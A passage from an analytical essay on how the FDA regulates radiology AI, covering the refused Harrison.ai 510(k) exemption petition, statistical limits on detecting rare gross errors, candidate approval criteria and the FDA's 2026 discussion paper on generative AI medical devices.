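The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed it. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's concerns. The petition would also have let each company judge its own risks and decide whether its monitoring plan was adequate, with no way for the FDA to evaluate the plan.

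The letter's most striking evidence comes from a single product code for detection or diagnosis software. According to Carey, every 510(k) that the FDA cleared under this code over several years had first been put on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai describes the same figure slightly differently, applying it to all the submissions filed and attributing the holds to testing problems "in most cases".

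The FDA takes this figure to show that experienced companies still submit inadequate tests, while Harrison.ai thinks a standard that every applicant fails at first "merit[s] a closer look". The figure alone doesn't show which is right, because a hold could mean a serious flaw in a study or a request for one more table. Either way, it counts against the petition. Experienced companies that test badly need a reviewer, and if the problem is that they can't tell what good testing requires, then a previous clearance hasn't taught them and removing the review wouldn't either.

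The agency also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists readily detect changes that make a product less safe. One legal reason for exempting a device is that users would notice such a change before it caused harm. The FDA replied that nobody may know an individual patient's true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a mistake. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a false alarm from a cancer without a biopsy.

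The mammogram example is about difficult findings. A radiologist who looked at the right part of the image would notice a gross error more easily, but would find it much harder to notice that such errors had become more common. Suppose a radiologist sees ten fractures a week, and an update doubles the software's rate of gross misses from one fracture in 1,000 to one in 500. The radiologist would encounter one such miss a year instead of one every two years, and would have no reason to suspect the update.

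#### What the petition left behind

After the refusal, Harrison.ai endorsed several suggestions from the public comments, including accepting standalone tests instead of reader studies as the main evidence. ACR had suggested something similar for products used only by doctors qualified to read the images unaided.

For rare errors, this could be a good exchange. The reader study for qXR-Detect took 10,836 readings, and similar effort would cover almost four reviews like the one described earlier, each of 30,000 archived images. But a standalone test can't show whether doctors do better with the software, and emergency physicians and family doctors also use qXR-Detect, so ACR's condition would probably rule out the exchange for this product. The exchange also wouldn't reveal more gross errors if companies kept the savings.

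Harrison.ai also wants the FDA to give more weight to evidence from other countries. The company reports that its products have affected the care of 6.7 million patients. If independent reviewers checked the results for 300,000 such patients against radiologists' reports and found no gross errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1 in 100,000, far lower than a reader study could show. Sales figures can't replace this review, because hospitals that never check for gross errors will rarely report any. The FDA would also need some assurance that US scanners and patients were similar.

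### Other criteria for approval

A regulator could use more specific criteria instead of relying on averages or demanding perfection. The hypothetical product with two gross misses per 10,000 X-rays is a useful test of each.

#### A limit on the worst subgroup

A regulator could require a minimum sensitivity, say 80%, in every important subgroup as well as overall. This would address failures that a group of patients share. It could have exposed the classifier that missed collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains, provided somebody had labelled which images showed drains.

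The main difficulty with testing each subgroup separately is the number of images required. If a classifier finds 90% of the disease in a subgroup, the manufacturer needs about 70 diseased images from that subgroup to show that its true sensitivity is above 80%. Ten non-overlapping subgroups would require about 700. A good product is also more likely to fail by chance when there are more subgroups. If it has a 10% chance of failing in each of ten subgroups, and the results are independent, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time. To reduce this risk, the regulator would have to ask for larger samples or let manufacturers retest a failed subgroup on new images.

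This limit would probably not keep the hypothetical product from being approved. Two gross misses in 10,000 X-rays would hardly change the sensitivity for any subgroup, unless the subgroup was very small or both misses had a cause that someone had thought to label.

#### A published stress test

Regulators could require manufacturers to run a stress test on readable but degraded images and publish the results. If blur or underexposure caused the product's two gross misses, the test would probably reveal the fault, because it would include hundreds of such images. But if an unusual skeleton caused them, the test would not reveal the fault unless the images happened to include such a skeleton.

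Publishing the test results would help even without a pass mark. A hospital with old portable X-ray machines could check whether the software tolerates the amount of noise in its own images. ACR notes that the summaries of 510(k) clearances are currently the public's main source of information on these products, so they would be an obvious place to publish the results. Some of the image alterations would still have to stay secret until the test.

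#### A ceiling on gross errors

The most direct solution is to limit gross errors separately. Suppose the regulator allows no more than 1 gross error per 10,000 images and requires a test of 30,000 images with none. The invented product would have a 0.25% chance of passing. A product with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass 74% of the time. But one with a rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would pass 22% of the time, so the regulator would reject many acceptable products unless it allowed a few errors in a larger test.

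Someone also has to decide which errors are gross. A panel of ten clinicians can judge whether an error was obvious, and the regulator can publish a list of findings that count as serious. Manufacturers will dispute some of the decisions, but a dispute about a few images is easier to resolve than one about the value of w. The regulator could set the ceiling near the clinicians' own rate, which answers the complaint that it holds software to a higher standard than people.

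A developer could easily meet a ceiling on missed disease alone by lowering the operating point until the software reported almost every image as abnormal. The regulator would have to keep its specificity requirements to prevent this. For software that checks for 100 findings, a ceiling might reduce the burden that Harrison.ai complains about, because one set of 30,000 images can test for gross errors of every kind. But the ceiling would apply to errors per image, so meeting it would show little about how the software performs on any single rare disease.

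#### Staged release

Under staged release, a regulator would first let a few hospitals use the product, with a radiologist reading every image before seeing the product's result. The regulator would allow wider sales only if the results were good. If ten hospitals ran the invented product on a total of 30,000 images, they would expect about six gross misses. If it were released everywhere at once and hospitals used it on five million images a year, it would expose patients to about 1,000 gross misses a year.

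Some experts want to oversee generative AI in a similar way. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* quotes one who would treat oversight "more like clinician training", with supervised use and regular recertification.

This works only if someone records the errors. According to ACR, a radiologist who disagrees with an AI result rarely stops to report it to the FDA's adverse event database, and usually writes the radiology report "and moves on". The hospitals in the first stage would therefore need software that automatically compares every AI result with the radiologist's report. Harrison.ai's proposal that products let hospitals export their results would have made this easier.

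A staged release to ten hospitals can also easily miss a fault that depends on a scanner none of them owns. And once a product is on sale, its manufacturer and customers have reasons to keep it on the market, so the regulator should decide, before the first hospital starts, what error rate would stop the release.

### Assessing software like a clinician

The FDA is considering another approach for generative AI, which produces new content, such as a written report, instead of a score. It set out its ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper issued on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't change the rules for conventional classifiers.

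It could still matter for imaging soon. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. In 2026, the FDA gave both products Breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not allow a company to sell the product.

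The FDA has usually relied on testing across a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it says generative AI may have too many of both for this to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It therefore suggests assessing the competence of such products much as medical schools and licensing bodies assess doctors. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the agency's point that nobody tests a doctor on every case they might meet.

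#### How the assessment would work

The FDA would first rate a product on how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Higher-risk products would need more evidence.

The manufacturer would then run benchmarks on the finished product. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten areas these could cover, including appropriate escalation of urgent cases, communication of uncertainty, robustness and performance in subgroups. Clinical confirmation would come next. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this could range from a test on old patient data or a silent trial to a prospective study, depending on the risk.

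Several parts of the approach that Innolitics describes would help to find implausible errors. False confidence would count as a safety failure, and people independent of the manufacturer would judge the outputs. But the robustness tests involve repeated runs, rephrased questions, reordered inputs and long conversations. For a product that reads X-rays, they would also need to include noise, blur and poor positioning.

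The comparison with doctors is also seriously flawed, because a pass on a limited set of questions is weaker evidence about software than about a doctor. An examiner can ask a trainee about a few dozen X-rays because people who read those correctly can nearly always read a slightly blurred one too. The tests on mammograms and skin lesions showed that this doesn't hold for neural networks. Each doctor also takes the exam separately, whereas a single pass for software would cover every copy in every hospital.

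#### The median clinician

The choice of comparison could determine whether gross errors count at all. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes FDA suggestions to compare a product with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

If the median clinician makes 50 errors per 10,000 X-rays, the invented product would pass easily with 32. Comparing the product with a panel could reveal its two gross misses, since almost every panel member would have seen the collapsed lung. But the product would still agree with the panel on 99.68% of X-rays, so the FDA would have to count gross disagreements separately to notice them. The FDA's framework includes severity, but according to Innolitics, the two scales determine how much evidence a manufacturer needs for the product as a whole, not how much weight each error gets.

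The paper does not set a pass mark. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) criticises it for not discussing how manufacturers should derive their acceptance criteria, which she thinks should come before any discussion of how to test. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, makes the related point that the FDA has not specified how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring.

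#### Less evidence before sale, more after it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps manufacturers through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the software and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as long as the product is in use and can find failures that nobody predicted.

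That is true, but some kinds of monitoring are poor at finding rare errors. One option in the paper is for clinicians to review a sample of real outputs periodically. If they reviewed 1,000 random outputs a month from the invented product, they would expect to find one gross miss every five months. In that time, a product used on five million images a year would make about 400 others. Repeating the original benchmarks wouldn't help if the fault didn't appear in them. Comparing every output with the radiologist's final report would find the problem much sooner, so a regulator that accepts less evidence before sale should require this kind of monitoring in return.

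The FDA may not make the exchange. Lenz points out that earlier guidance let data collected after sale fill some gaps in the evidence for new types of device, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

#### The responses

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports assessing a product's risk by how independently it operates and the consequences of its errors. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment.

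Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA could adopt these ideas under existing law. According to Mondaq's article on the paper's break with the past, Congress would almost certainly have to change the statute. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, and that the FDA may need new powers only for the proposals on monitoring after sale.

Formal policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance much later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, including the first change control plans in 2020. It may well do the same here. The first manufacturer to seek clearance for software that drafts chest X-ray reports would then help determine how much evidence about gross errors the FDA expects from other manufacturers.
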